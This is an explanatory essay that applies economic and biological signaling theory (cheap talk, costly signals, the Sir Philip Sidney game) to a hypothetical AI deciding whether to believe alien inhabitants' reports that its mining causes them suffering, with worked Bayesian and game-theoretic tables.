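# Honest Signaling Theory and the Trustworthiness of Alien Reports of Suffering

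## Signals, cues and two questions about an alien's report of pain

Signaling theory is a family of models in economics and biology about communication between parties whose interests may differ. Its central problem is to explain when a receiver can believe a sender who would gain by lying. Economists wrote such models for people, and biologists used them to explain why nestlings beg, why frogs croak and why birds call when a hawk appears. The models are also relevant to a being from another world that says it is suffering. No one has received a message from another world, so every claim about alien senders has to be inferred from the models and from life on Earth.

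Suppose an artificial intelligence travels to other stars ahead of human settlers and starts mining a metal-rich planet for them. Inhabitants who evolved on the planet begin to transmit, and the AI decodes their report that the mining causes them agony and that they want it to stop. Stopping would deprive the settlers of a lot of metal, but continuing would be terrible if the report is true. The AI must decide whether to stop, but it cannot check the report by looking inside the inhabitants, because nobody has ever studied a body like theirs.

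That decision involves two questions. The first is whether the report reliably tracks a real state of the sender, so that the inhabitants would have sent something else, or nothing, if the mining did them no harm. The second is whether that state is an unpleasant conscious experience, or only damage plus behavior that responds to damage. The answer to one question does not settle the other. A plant that releases a chemical when a caterpillar chews it may signal chewing very reliably, but few people think that it suffers. An inhabitant may be in agony and still send a message that is worthless as evidence, because it would have sent the same words without the agony.

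Signaling theory addresses whether signals are reliable. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) lists games that biologists have built for plants and the animals that eat them, and for cells inside a single body. The mathematics is the same whether or not the sender has a mind, so inferring felt suffering from a reliable signal requires another kind of evidence.

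### Signals and cues

The sender is the party whose state is in question, and the receiver is the party that acts. A hungry nestling is a sender and its parent is a receiver. On the planet, the inhabitants are senders and the AI, with the settlers behind it, is the receiver. The nestling's hunger is hidden, meaning that the parent cannot observe it directly. If it could, there would be no need for signals, as Számadó and colleagues point out for mate choice.

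A signal is a trait or act that evolved, or that someone chose, because of its effect on a receiver. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count the length of a bird's tail as a signal if selection has made the tail longer than is best for flight because the extra length influences others. The tail itself is not a signal, since birds need tails to fly. The inhabitants' transmission is a signal by this definition because they send it to make the AI stop.

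A cue is something that a receiver can learn from although nobody produced it to influence anyone. Chemicals in human sweat attract mosquitoes, for example, which does not benefit the person sweating. The AI might notice cues too, such as that the inhabitants have abandoned every settlement within fifty kilometers of the pits, or that their young die more often downwind of the dust. Cues are useful to a wary receiver because nobody has had a motive to distort them, but this holds only while the senders do not know that the receiver is watching. Once the inhabitants learn that the AI counts empty settlements, they can empty some on purpose, and the cue becomes a signal.

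Biologists disagree about how much more a signal requires, and Billings and Blumstein (2019) collect the rival definitions. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1978) required only that selection appear to have shaped the sender's act to change the receiver's behavior to the sender's advantage. John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003) added that the receiver's response must also have evolved. *The evolution of communication* (2010) similarly classes the behavior as coercion if only the act was designed for the purpose, and as a cue if only the reaction was.

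The stricter definition matters for a first contact because the AI has no response that evolved, or that anyone designed, for pleas from this species. At most it has a response that its makers designed for human pleas. *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) calls the general difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, since signals and responses are useless without each other. It finds two ways around this in the empirical literature. In ritualization, senders exaggerate a cue that receivers already read. In sensory manipulation, senders exploit a reaction that receivers already have for some other reason. Inhabitants who had studied human broadcasts and learned which words make humans stop work would be using sensory manipulation. Their message might still be true, but the AI's inclination to be moved by it would be no evidence either way, because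 they would have chosen the words to trigger that inclination.

### What "honest" means, and what it does not

Biologists call a signal honest even if the sender has no intention of being truthful. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable if some feature of it correlates consistently with an attribute of the sender or its surroundings, and receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute. For example, large male frogs have deeper croaks than small ones. If females do better by mating with large males, the croak is an honest signal of size. The correlation may be fairly weak, as long as receivers do better on average by heeding the signal than by ignoring it.

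The second condition is easy to overlook. Searcy and Nowicki concede that an observer can never be certain that females need to know about size, since it might be age that matters to them. The AI has a more serious version of this problem. The inhabitants' reports might correlate closely with how much land the mines have taken and hardly at all with pain, which would make them honest signals about land. An engineer who compared the reports with the growth of the pits would find a close fit and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the reports were reliable about pain.

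Sincerity is therefore a separate question, and a false report, a strategic report and a sincere but mistaken report are different things. A report is false if the mining does not hurt the inhabitants, whatever they believe. It is strategic if they send it to influence what the AI does. A strategic report can still be true, as most cries for help are. A report is sincere but mistaken if the inhabitants believe it and it is wrong. For example, they might blame the machines for an epidemic that happened to break out in the month the mines opened.

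Searcy and Nowicki distinguish deception from error by whether the signaler benefits. A bird that gives an alarm call with no predator near has made an error if it gains nothing when its neighbors flee. If it does gain, the call is deceptive, whether or not the bird intended to deceive. They argue that the gains and losses are the same either way, so mental states are largely irrelevant to how selection shapes the signal. By that standard, the inhabitants who wrongly blame the mines, and who get their land back when the AI stops, have deceived it without lying.

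That verdict is useful to the AI, although it sounds unfair to the inhabitants. Beliefs that benefit their holders can spread, by selection or by culture, among senders who are completely convinced of them. A perfect lie detector would pass all of these senders without showing whether their reports are reliable.

### Conflict of interest and equilibrium

A conflict of interest exists when sender and receiver would choose different responses even if both knew the truth. For example, a nestling would take more food than its parent would choose to give it. On the planet, suppose the settlers would stop mining to prevent agony but not mild irritation, while the inhabitants want the mining stopped either way. Inhabitants who feel only irritation then gain by reporting agony. If they instead wanted the mining to continue, perhaps because they traded in the metal, a report of agony would be far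 easier to believe.

Searcy and Nowicki distinguish the overlapping interests of relatives, the divergent interests of prospective mates, and the directly opposed interests of animals fighting over food or territory. The conflict over the planet's land and metal is close to a fight over territory, but the settlers' interests may be less opposed to the inhabitants' if they care what happens to strangers. If they cared nothing for the inhabitants, they would have no reason to listen to them.

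A pattern of signaling and responding is an equilibrium when neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. For example, some birds call when they see a hawk, and their neighbors flee when they hear the call. The neighbors have no reason to change, because a bird that ignored the calls would risk being caught. But the callers may gain from false alarms if these drive rivals away from food. In that case, honest calling is an equilibrium only if something offsets that gain.

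The planet has the same structure. Suppose the inhabitants transmit only when the mining hurts them, and the AI stops whenever they transmit. The AI has no reason to change its behavior, but unhurt inhabitants do, because one transmission would rid them of the mines. Unless something holds them back, they transmit too, and the AI learns to disregard the message and do whatever it would have done without one. Economists and biologists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same message and the receiver learns nothing from it. The equilibrium is stable, and it is a disaster for inhabitants who really are in agony, because nothing they say distinguishes them from the rest.

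Many biologists would offer some reassurance here. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal Reliability and Intraspecific Deception*, write that signals at evolutionary equilibrium should be reliable on average, because otherwise receivers would do better to ignore them. This allows some deception, but only a limited amount. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, disagree and hold that signals can persist without being honest on average.

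The AI can set the dispute aside, because the reassurance does not apply to it on either view. The argument depends on a long history in which gullible receivers were harmed by their gullibility. The inhabitants' neighbors may have such a history with them, but the AI does not, because it arrived last month.

### What a report is worth as evidence

How far a report should move the AI's belief is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, before any message, that the mining hurts the inhabitants. Let *s* be the chance that they send the report if it does hurt them, and *f* the chance that they send it if it does not. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the report:

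*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If *p* is 30%, we would expect mining to hurt the inhabitants on 300 of 1,000 planets that look alike to the AI on arrival. If inhabitants send the report 90% of the time whether or not they suffer, the AI receives 270 reports from sufferers and 630 from non-sufferers. Sufferers sent 30% of those 900 reports, so receiving one doesn't change the AI's estimate. If sufferers instead send it 90% of the time and non-sufferers 10%, the AI receives 270 true reports and 70 false ones, so a report raises its estimate to about 79% (270 out of 340).

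The sufferers behave the same way in both cases, and the text of the message is the same. The cases differ only in how the non-sufferers behave. The table varies how often non-sufferers send the message, and also shows what the AI should conclude if it receives no message.

| Non-sufferers who send the report | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
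| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 1% | 97% | 4% |

Getting more sufferers to send the report helps much less. If every sufferer sent it and 10% of non-sufferers still did, belief that the sender is suffering would rise only from 79% to 81%. The AI therefore needs to ask what keeps non-sufferers from sending the report. One possible answer is a cost that is higher for those not in need.

The result also depends on the AI's starting estimate that the alien is suffering. If that estimate had been 3%, the same fairly good report, which a sufferer is nine times as likely to send as anyone else, would have raised it to about 22%. Cues can change the starting estimate before anyone sends a report.

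The low figures for silence in the right-hand column assume that sufferers nearly always report their suffering. If only a fifth of them could, because the rest had no transmitters or were afraid to use them, silence would lower the AI's belief in suffering only from 30% to about 28%, even if just 10% of non-sufferers sent reports. Repeated reports are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may not be independent. Two independent reports, each nine times more likely to come from sufferers, would raise the belief from 30% to 97%. But a non-sufferer that has decided to transmit once has the same reasons to transmit again, and a million inhabitants following one agreed policy provide about as much evidence as a single inhabitant would.

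### How far the theory travels

A signaling game needs only hidden information and parties whose interests differ, and neither is specific to Earth. Számadó and colleagues (2023) list examples ranging from conflicts between genes, to predators and prey, to misinformation in human societies, and the players in these examples share no common psychology. In the biological cases, natural selection pushes senders toward whatever benefits them. Learning and deliberate planning do the same, so the reasoning should hold for an engineered sender as well as an evolved one.

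Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, apply signaling theory to alien senders and advise humans to take nothing in an alien message at face value. They are more cautious about engineered minds and limit their analysis to naturally evolved ones. That limit seems right for their claims about disgust and search habits, which depend on how a mind came about, but it matters less for signaling.

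They also argue that intimidating rivals is the only usual function of signals that makes sense between the stars, since aliens would not be related closely enough to humans to care about their welfare. A plea for mercy would then be pointless. But kinship is just one source of concern for others. A plea on the planet can have a point if the settlers, or the AI on their behalf, give some weight to suffering in beings that share no ancestor with them.

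Numbers from animal studies may not apply to the inhabitants. Kinship limits the conflict between a nestling and its parent, but the inhabitants are not related to the AI. A small frog has trouble croaking deeply because pitch depends largely on the length of its vocal cords, and a species that speaks by radio has no such limit. An engineered sender could even redesign whatever part of itself ties its display to its condition. If researchers found that well-fed nestlings beg as though starving 10% of the time, the AI would still have no grounds for using 10% in the formula.

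## Cheap words and conflicting interests

Transmitting takes the inhabitants almost no effort or resources, and the AI cannot check what they send. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Whether a receiver can believe them depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

### When interests coincide

The philosopher David Lewis described the case in which the players' interests agree completely in *Convention* (1969). In his signaling game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and shows one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits one of the states, and both players win if the act fits the state. On the planet, the states could be that the machines hurt the inhabitants or that they don't, the signals could be a red and a blue light, and the acts could be stopping the machines or keeping them running. This is a Lewis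 game only if the inhabitants want harmless machines to keep running, perhaps because the inhabitants receive a share of the metal.

Red means nothing at the start. The players can win every time whether red or blue stands for pain. Whichever code they settle on will last because it is an equilibrium.

The AI and the inhabitants can also arrive at a shared code by accident, which avoids the chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose the two states are equally common, and by chance hurt inhabitants show red 55% of the time and unhurt ones 45%. An AI that notices this does best to stop mining on red, since red now means a 55% chance of pain. Hurt inhabitants then do best to show red every time, and unhurt ones to show blue, so the colors gain meaning without any cost or penalty. But if mining hurts the inhabitants on only 10% of planets, the same difference means that a red light raises the chance of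 pain to just 12%, and the AI still wins most often by continuing to mine whatever the color.

So shared interests make belief possible without guaranteeing it. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that every cheap talk game has a pooling equilibrium, which economists call "babbling". Babbling can persist even if both sides would gain from a shared code.

If interests are directly opposed, neither side can do better than babbling. The same is true of a choice between stopping and carrying on if the sender wants one answer whatever the truth. Inhabitants who want the mines gone whether or not the mining hurts them are in that position, so they end up pooling. According to Wolitzky, the economist Thomas Schelling noticed the contrast between common and opposed interests in 1960, and curiosity about the cases in between led to the model that economists still start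 from.

### When interests partly conflict

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced that model. In its usual textbook version, the severity of the inhabitants' suffering is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (the worst the AI thinks possible), with every value equally likely. The AI responds with an amount of help on the same scale, such as the share of the mines it closes. If it knew the severity was 0.40, it would close 40% of them. The inhabitants always want a fixed amount more help than the AI would give if it knew the severity. This difference is called the bias, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the help given and the help it wants, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

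Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the AI believes any number it hears. Inhabitants at 0.40 report 0.45 and get exactly what they want. An AI that works this out will subtract 0.05 from every report. The inhabitants will then add 0.10 instead, and the AI will have to subtract more, so no code that conveys exact values is stable.

A vague code can be stable. Suppose the inhabitants have only three messages, "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and the AI responds to each with the midpoint of the range it covers. Inhabitants on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two responses, because otherwise those just beside the boundary would switch messages. Wolitzky finds that each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 0.2. If the lowest range has width *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is about 0.13.

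| Message | Severity it covers | Help the AI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Inhabitants whose suffering is 0.40 want help of 0.45. Reporting "moderate" suffering gets them 0.30, which is 0.15 too little, and reporting "severe" gets them 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. They therefore truthfully report "moderate", even though lying would carry no penalty and nobody could catch them.

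The model's senders stay truthful because they dislike getting too much help. Whether the model applies to real senders depends on whether they share this dislike. Inhabitants who work in the mines, or who fear that the settlers will retaliate over lost metal, might think closing 73% of the mines is worse than closing 30%. But inhabitants who would be glad to see every mine closed have no reason to report only "moderate" suffering.

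A fourth message is impossible at this bias, since four ranges, each 0.2 longer than the last, would need a scale at least 1.2 long. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general thresholds. The maximum number of messages falls to three when *b* reaches 1/24, to two at 1/12, and to one, which conveys nothing, at 1/4. The table below compares several biases. Its last two columns give the AI's average loss as a percentage of its loss if it heard nothing. These percentages can be calculated from the widths of the ranges with a formula in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026).

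| Bias *b* | Messages | Top message covers | Loss left by cheap talk | Loss left if the AI grants requests up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 4% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 50% |

The ranges widen toward the top, so the AI learns least about the worst suffering. At a bias of 0.05, it responds the same way to a severity of 0.50 and a severity of 1, and its average loss is 16 times as large among "severe" cases as among "mild" ones. The ranges widen this way because the inhabitants are tempted to overstate their suffering, which makes high claims the least credible. If they wanted less help than the AI would give, perhaps because they distrusted it, the ranges would widen toward the bottom and reports would be most precise for the worst cases.

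The vagueness hurts the inhabitants too. At a bias of 0.05, their average loss is about 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if they had to report exactly. Before they know how bad the mining will be, they would therefore prefer to be unable to exaggerate. A reputation to protect or a penalty for lying might stop them from exaggerating.

The AI could also bind itself in advance to grant whatever the inhabitants ask for, up to a limit of 1 − *b* (last column of the table). Wolitzky reports that this is the best such rule for any bias below one half. The inhabitants then ask for exactly what they want, because the AI will no longer discount their requests, and the AI grants *b* too much in most cases. Even at a bias of 0.25, where words convey nothing, the promise halves the AI's loss. But the settlers would have to trust the AI to keep a promise it would later regret, and somebody would have to estimate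 the bias of a species nobody had met.

The figures for cheap talk are also a best case, because they depend on both sides settling on the most informative code, and babbling is possible at every bias. They also depend on severity being continuous. If mining caused either extreme suffering (1) or none (0), unhurt inhabitants with a bias of 0.25 would prefer no help to full help, so a plain yes or no would be truthful.

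Even inhabitants who want as many closures as possible may be believable about which mine is worse. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller of two goods tells a buyer which one is better. In the mining case, suppose the AI will close at most one of two mines, and only if the harm it expects there exceeds the value of the metal. Suppose also the harm at each mine and the value of the metal are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a message, the AI expects a harm of 1/2 at either mine and closes one in half of all cases. If the inhabitants name the worse mine, it expects a harm of 2/3 there and closes it in two thirds of cases. The AI would close the other mine just as often if they named that one instead, so they gain nothing by lying.

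Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. If the inhabitants cared even slightly about something else, such as the better farmland beside one of the mines, that might decide which mine they named. And if harm at one mine tends to occur alongside harm at the other, the comparison gives little evidence about whether the inhabitants suffer at all.

### Todd and Miller on messages from other worlds

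Todd and Miller, in the main attempt to apply signaling theory to alien messages, put the conflict of interest between species near the hopeless end of this range. They advise taking nothing at face value because they think most signals on Earth evolved to manipulate receivers for the signaler's benefit, not to inform them. They include human language in this, and regard most of it as influence, rhetoric and seduction.

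They argue by elimination that only signals meant to intimidate rivals make sense between the stars. Most other biological signals, they say, deter predators, attract mates or solicit help from parents and kin. Hunting humans for food would not be worthwhile, aliens would find the idea of mating with humans disgusting, and the lack of kinship rules out appeals for help. A receiver should therefore expect a display of strength and judge it by how powerful, precise and long-lasting it is. The receiver learns less from a claim to own ten million battle cruisers than from the energy the sender burns in transmitting it.

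They warn about messages that humans might send. "If we send a weak signal, we signal weakness," they write. A faint transmission from a single planet would reveal a young species with few defenses, living on a world with water and oxygen. A strong one would mark the species as a threat. They recommend silence and expect prudent aliens to broadcast little more than some prime numbers. By this reasoning, a plea for mercy is about the worst message a species could send, because it reveals that the sender can't protect itself.

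The advice against taking an alien's words at face value is sound, but those words can still be useful. The inhabitants with a bias of 0.05 are trying to manipulate the AI, yet their messages remove about four fifths of its loss. How useful an alien's words are depends on the size of its bias, not just on whether it intends to manipulate.

The list of functions is a weaker argument. It describes what evolution has produced on Earth, mostly between members of one species, and a sender who plans ahead can try something unprecedented. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, sides with Todd and Miller on whether strangers would care, arguing that empathy evolved for dealing with one's own species and is unlikely to extend to wholly unrelated organisms. But some people give up money to spare octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Helping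 kin can't explain that concern, though the concern doesn't prove that people would also care about a being with which they share no ancestor.

Kent (2011) argues in *Too Damned Quiet?* that we can't assume any species capable of star travel would value cooperation, since everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources. That is a reason for humans to be careful about whom they call. In the mining case the inhabitants are the ones calling, so the question is whether the settlers are kind. The settlers can find out how much they care by asking one another, but the inhabitants have to guess. If they guess that nobody cares, they may say nothing however much they suffer.

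Compassion reduces the conflict, because settlers who give more weight to the inhabitants' pain will choose a response closer to the one the inhabitants want. But inhabitants who care nothing for the settlers' losses will still want somewhat more, as a nestling wants more food than a devoted parent would give. Compassion also makes false pleas worthwhile, since the inhabitants would gain nothing by deceiving settlers whom no plea could move.

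Trade could also narrow the gap. Todd and Miller allow for dealings that benefit both sides, and they note that ideas, unlike land or food, keep their value when shared. But they doubt that humans could convincingly offer trade to aliens unless the two sides' science and technology were closely matched. Lane thinks information is the only thing an advanced civilization would want from another star system, since shipping materials would cost more than producing them at home. But he expects such a civilization to gather information with hidden probes and to destroy the source once it looks dangerous. Trade would therefore narrow the gap only if the AI needs the inhabitants' willing help. If it can secretly copy everything they know, they have nothing to trade. But when their engineers know things about the planet that the AI cannot learn alone, both sides lose if relations break down, so a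 report of moderate pain becomes easier to believe.

The argument about weakness is strongest for broadcasts to unknown listeners. An AI already mining a planet knows where the inhabitants live and has seen that they cannot stop the machines, so a plea reveals little more. On planets it has not yet reached, fear of a hostile listener may keep sufferers silent.

### What a second sender adds

The AI could try to get around these limits by asking more than one inhabitant. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let a decision maker consult two experts in turn. If the experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

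A million inhabitants who all want their land back are biased in the same direction. The AI would learn more from inhabitants who would lose income if the mines closed, such as those who sell food to the operators, because they would be speaking against their own interest if they also said that the mining is agony. Even then, the AI should not expect precise reports. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires the outcome to hold up when senders observe the truth imperfectly, and finds that they still reveal only a range that contains the truth, much as a single sender does. The best pair of senders to consult has small and opposite biases.

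In theory the AI could also get the truth from two senders with the same bias. It would ask both for the exact severity and, if their answers differed, do something both hate, so neither would gain by exaggerating alone. In a 1999 draft of a paper on consulting several experts, Battaglini rejects such arrangements as implausible because they fail if there is even a tiny chance that a sender has made an honest mistake. On the planet, if one inhabitant misjudged the severity, the AI would harm inhabitants who might already be in agony.

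Battaglini (2002), *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two senders can generally reveal everything if the question has more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest. A 1999 draft of the paper illustrates this with the 1977 debate over the American Clean Air Act. Environmental groups presented evidence on health, the car industry presented evidence on jobs, and each largely ignored the other's subject.

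Suppose the mines produce both dust and noise. The inhabitants downwind want the dust cut by 0.3 more than the settlers would choose, but agree with the settlers about noise. Those beside the pits want the noise cut by 0.3 more, but agree about dust. The AI should ask the downwind group how bad the noise is and the pit group how bad the dust is. Neither gains by lying, because each wants the AI to judge the other group's problem accurately. The method fails if both groups want extra help with dust and noise in the same proportions. It can also fail when the possible answers are limited. Wolitzky cites work by Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), which shows that a sender may then distort one answer to make room for more help with the other problem.

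The proof assumes that both senders observe the truth, which is a more serious difficulty for reports of suffering. The pit group can see coughing, abandoned houses and early deaths downwind, but it can't feel its neighbors' pain, so it can testify mostly to damage and behavior. Only the downwind group has direct access to the pain, and it has an interest in exaggerating.

The proof also assumes that the senders don't make deals, though two groups that share a planet and a language could easily do so. Without a deal, each group loses 0.3² = 0.09, because the AI does less about its problem than the group wants. If each agrees to overstate the other's problem by 0.15, each loses 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, half as much.

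Senders who have never made a deal may still not be independent. They may rely on one transmitter, repeat one doctor's diagnosis, or share a belief that spread because it served them all. If each sufferer independently reports 90% of the time, 100 sufferers would produce about 90 reports, and all 100 would report on only about one planet in 38,000. Receiving 100 identical pleas therefore suggests that something coordinated them. Between 85 and 95 pleas, differently worded and from settlements with no contact, would be far better evidence, unless the inhabitants had anticipated this reasoning and arranged for some of them to stay silent.

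## How a costly plea for help can be honest

Suppose that, instead of relying on words alone, the inhabitants burn part of their harvest where the AI can see it, then ask it to stop the mining. They lose the grain whatever the AI does next, but that alone isn't evidence of suffering, because unhurt inhabitants who want their land back might burn some too. The fire is proof of suffering only if the loss is too large for unhurt inhabitants to accept in exchange for an end to the mining, but small enough for suffering ones to accept. Economists and biologists have worked out when such a loss exists and how much this kind of honest signaling wastes.

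### Diplomas, tails and begging chicks

The economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 model is about job applicants. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a diploma. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, and a year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half and 1 to everyone else, able workers spend 0.75 to gain 1. Less able workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't study. Employers can then tell from the diploma who is able, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

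In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that animal signals are reliable because they are costly. A long tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators, so a weak male can't safely grow one. According to Scientific American's *Hunger Game*, the principle was the standard explanation of animal honesty for decades, especially after the game theorist Alan Grafen proved in 1990 that such a system can be stable. Theorists have since refuted the general claim that honest signals must be costly, but a cost can still keep a signal honest in some circumstances.

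In Spence's and Grafen's models, the signal costs some senders more than others. In Charles Godfray's 1991 model of begging nestlings, as *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains, a given amount of begging costs every chick the same, but an extra meal is worth more to a hungry chick than to a fed one. The burnt harvest fits Godfray's model better than Spence's, because burning a ton of grain costs every inhabitant the same, but inhabitants differ in how much they would gain if the machines stopped.

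### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Also in 1991, John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a game with two players and one flask of water. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, an English statesman who was wounded at the Battle of Zutphen in the sixteenth century and gave his water to a comrade with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." One player holds the flask. The other needs the water either badly or only slightly, and only that player knows which. The second player can send a costly signal of need or stay silent at no cost, and the holder then decides whether to give up the water.

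Maynard Smith made the players relatives, so that each has an evolutionary interest in the other's survival. The settlers and the inhabitants have no common ancestor, so the version below replaces relatedness with two weights of concern. This change is not part of his model, but it has a partial precedent. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, credit Maynard Smith with pointing out that the game applies to any two individuals with a stake in each other's survival, such as a mated pair. Unlike relatedness, which is a single number that runs both ways and never exceeds 1, the weights can differ between the two sides and can exceed 1.

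The numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter. Relief means the AI stops the mining. It is worth 0.8 to inhabitants who are suffering and 0.3 to those who aren't, because they would still like their land back. The settlers lose metal worth 0.2 to them. Their weight of concern is 0.5, so they count a gain or loss to the inhabitants half as much as an equal one of their own. The AI acts on the settlers' behalf and uses the same weight.

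| | Inhabitants suffer | Inhabitants don't suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the inhabitants from relief | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The same gain as the settlers count it | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Settlers' loss of metal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Net value of relief to the settlers | 0.2 | −0.05 |

The settlers would stop mining if the inhabitants were suffering and continue if they were not. Knowing which is true matters to their decision only because their concern for the inhabitants is moderate. If they gave the inhabitants' welfare a weight below 0.25, they would keep mining even if they were certain the inhabitants were in agony, so pleading would be pointless. If the weight were above about 0.67, they would stop even for inhabitants who merely wanted the land, so the inhabitants would not need to prove they were suffering.

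### How much the plea must cost

Let *c* be the cost of the plea and *v* the weight the inhabitants give to the settlers. Suppose the AI grants every plea that comes with a fire of the required size and keeps mining if it sees no fire.

Sufferers who plead gain 0.8 from relief. They pay *c* for the fire, and they also mind the settlers' loss of 0.2 to the extent that they care about the settlers, which comes to 0.2*v*. Pleading is worthwhile for them if *c* is less than 0.8 − 0.2*v*. The same sum for non-sufferers starts from 0.3, so they stay silent if *c* is more than 0.3 − 0.2*v*. The plea is honest when both conditions hold:

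0.3 − 0.2*v* < *c* < 0.8 − 0.2*v*

At each end of the range, one group is indifferent between pleading and staying silent. The usual convention is that indifferent senders act honestly, so the lower end is the lowest cost at which a plea is believable.

| Inhabitants' concern for the settlers, *v* | Cheapest believable plea | Most that sufferers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (they welcome the settlers' losses) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
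| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Inhabitants who give the settlers' losses a weight of 1.5 or more can be believed without a fire, because the unhurt ones would rather do without the land than impose the loss on the settlers. A weight of 1.5 would be extraordinary as altruism, since it means minding the settlers' losses more than one's own. But inhabitants could reach it out of self-interest if they depended on the settlers, for example if they lost one and a half units in trade for every unit of metal the settlers lost. Above a weight of 4, even inhabitants in agony would keep quiet to spare the settlers, so the AI would be wrong to take their silence as a sign that they were unhurt.

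The minimum cost depends on what the unhurt would gain by lying and, as Bergstrom and Lachmann stress, not on how common the unhurt are. Suppose one non-suffering community in a thousand sits on sacred ground and would gain 0.7 from the mines' closure instead of 0.3. To keep that community honest, the AI would have to demand a fire costing 0.7 (with *v* at 0) from everyone, leaving genuine sufferers a net gain of only 0.1. Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest that the rare type would more plausibly get away with cheating while everyone else signals at the lower cost. The AI should probably accept that, because one false plea in a thousand hardly weakens the evidence.

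The greater difficulty is that the AI has to know how much unhurt members of a species it met last month value relief. If it assumes 0.3 and the truth is 0.5, it will mistake a fire costing 0.4 for proof of agony, when unhurt members would light one too.

Godfray's nestlings can beg more or less intensely and receive more or less food. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, set out the version by the economists Nöldeke and Samuelson, in which the chick's cost must equal what the extra food costs the parent times a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 divided by the parent's relatedness to the chick, minus the chick's relatedness to its siblings. If both are one half, it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With weights of concern in place of relatedness, inhabitants who care nothing for the settlers would have to bear a cost twice what the settlers lose by helping if the settlers'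 weight is 0.5, and ten times that loss if it is 0.1. The same paper proves that other cost schedules also keep begging honest if the cost of a signal may depend on the chick's condition.

### When demanding proof is wasteful

If the numbers are right and the inhabitants care nothing for the settlers, a fire costing 0.3 lets the AI tell sufferers from non-sufferers perfectly. But the sufferers have to burn their harvest, and settlers who care about them will count that as a loss too. If the settlers give the sufferers' losses a weight of 0.5, each fire is a loss of 0.15 to the settlers. Relief for a sufferer who has pleaded is therefore worth 0.05 to them overall, not 0.2.

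The AI could also avoid the fires by helping nobody or helping everybody. Suppose half of all planets like this one have suffering inhabitants. If the AI helps everyone, the settlers gain 0.2 in half the cases and lose 0.05 in the other half, which averages 0.075. If it demands proof, they gain 0.05 in half the cases and nothing in the rest, which averages 0.025. Helping everyone gains them three times as much on average, even though half the help goes to inhabitants who don't need it.

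If only a tenth of such planets have suffering inhabitants, demanding proof becomes better than helping everyone. Helping everyone gives the settlers 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.025, which is worse than ignoring everyone. Demanding proof gives them 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

| Share of planets with suffering inhabitants | Settlers, help everyone | Settlers, demand proof | Inhabitants, help everyone | Inhabitants, demand proof |
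|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| 10% | −0.025 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The settlers should demand proof only if the chance of suffering is below a quarter. The inhabitants always do better on average when they are helped without proof, as the last two columns show, and so do the sufferers among them, who keep 0.8 instead of 0.5. An AI that ignored the burnt grain would value proof at 0.1 when the chance of suffering is one half, compared with 0.075 for helping everyone. It would therefore demand proof and make the inhabitants destroy their food for a worse result.

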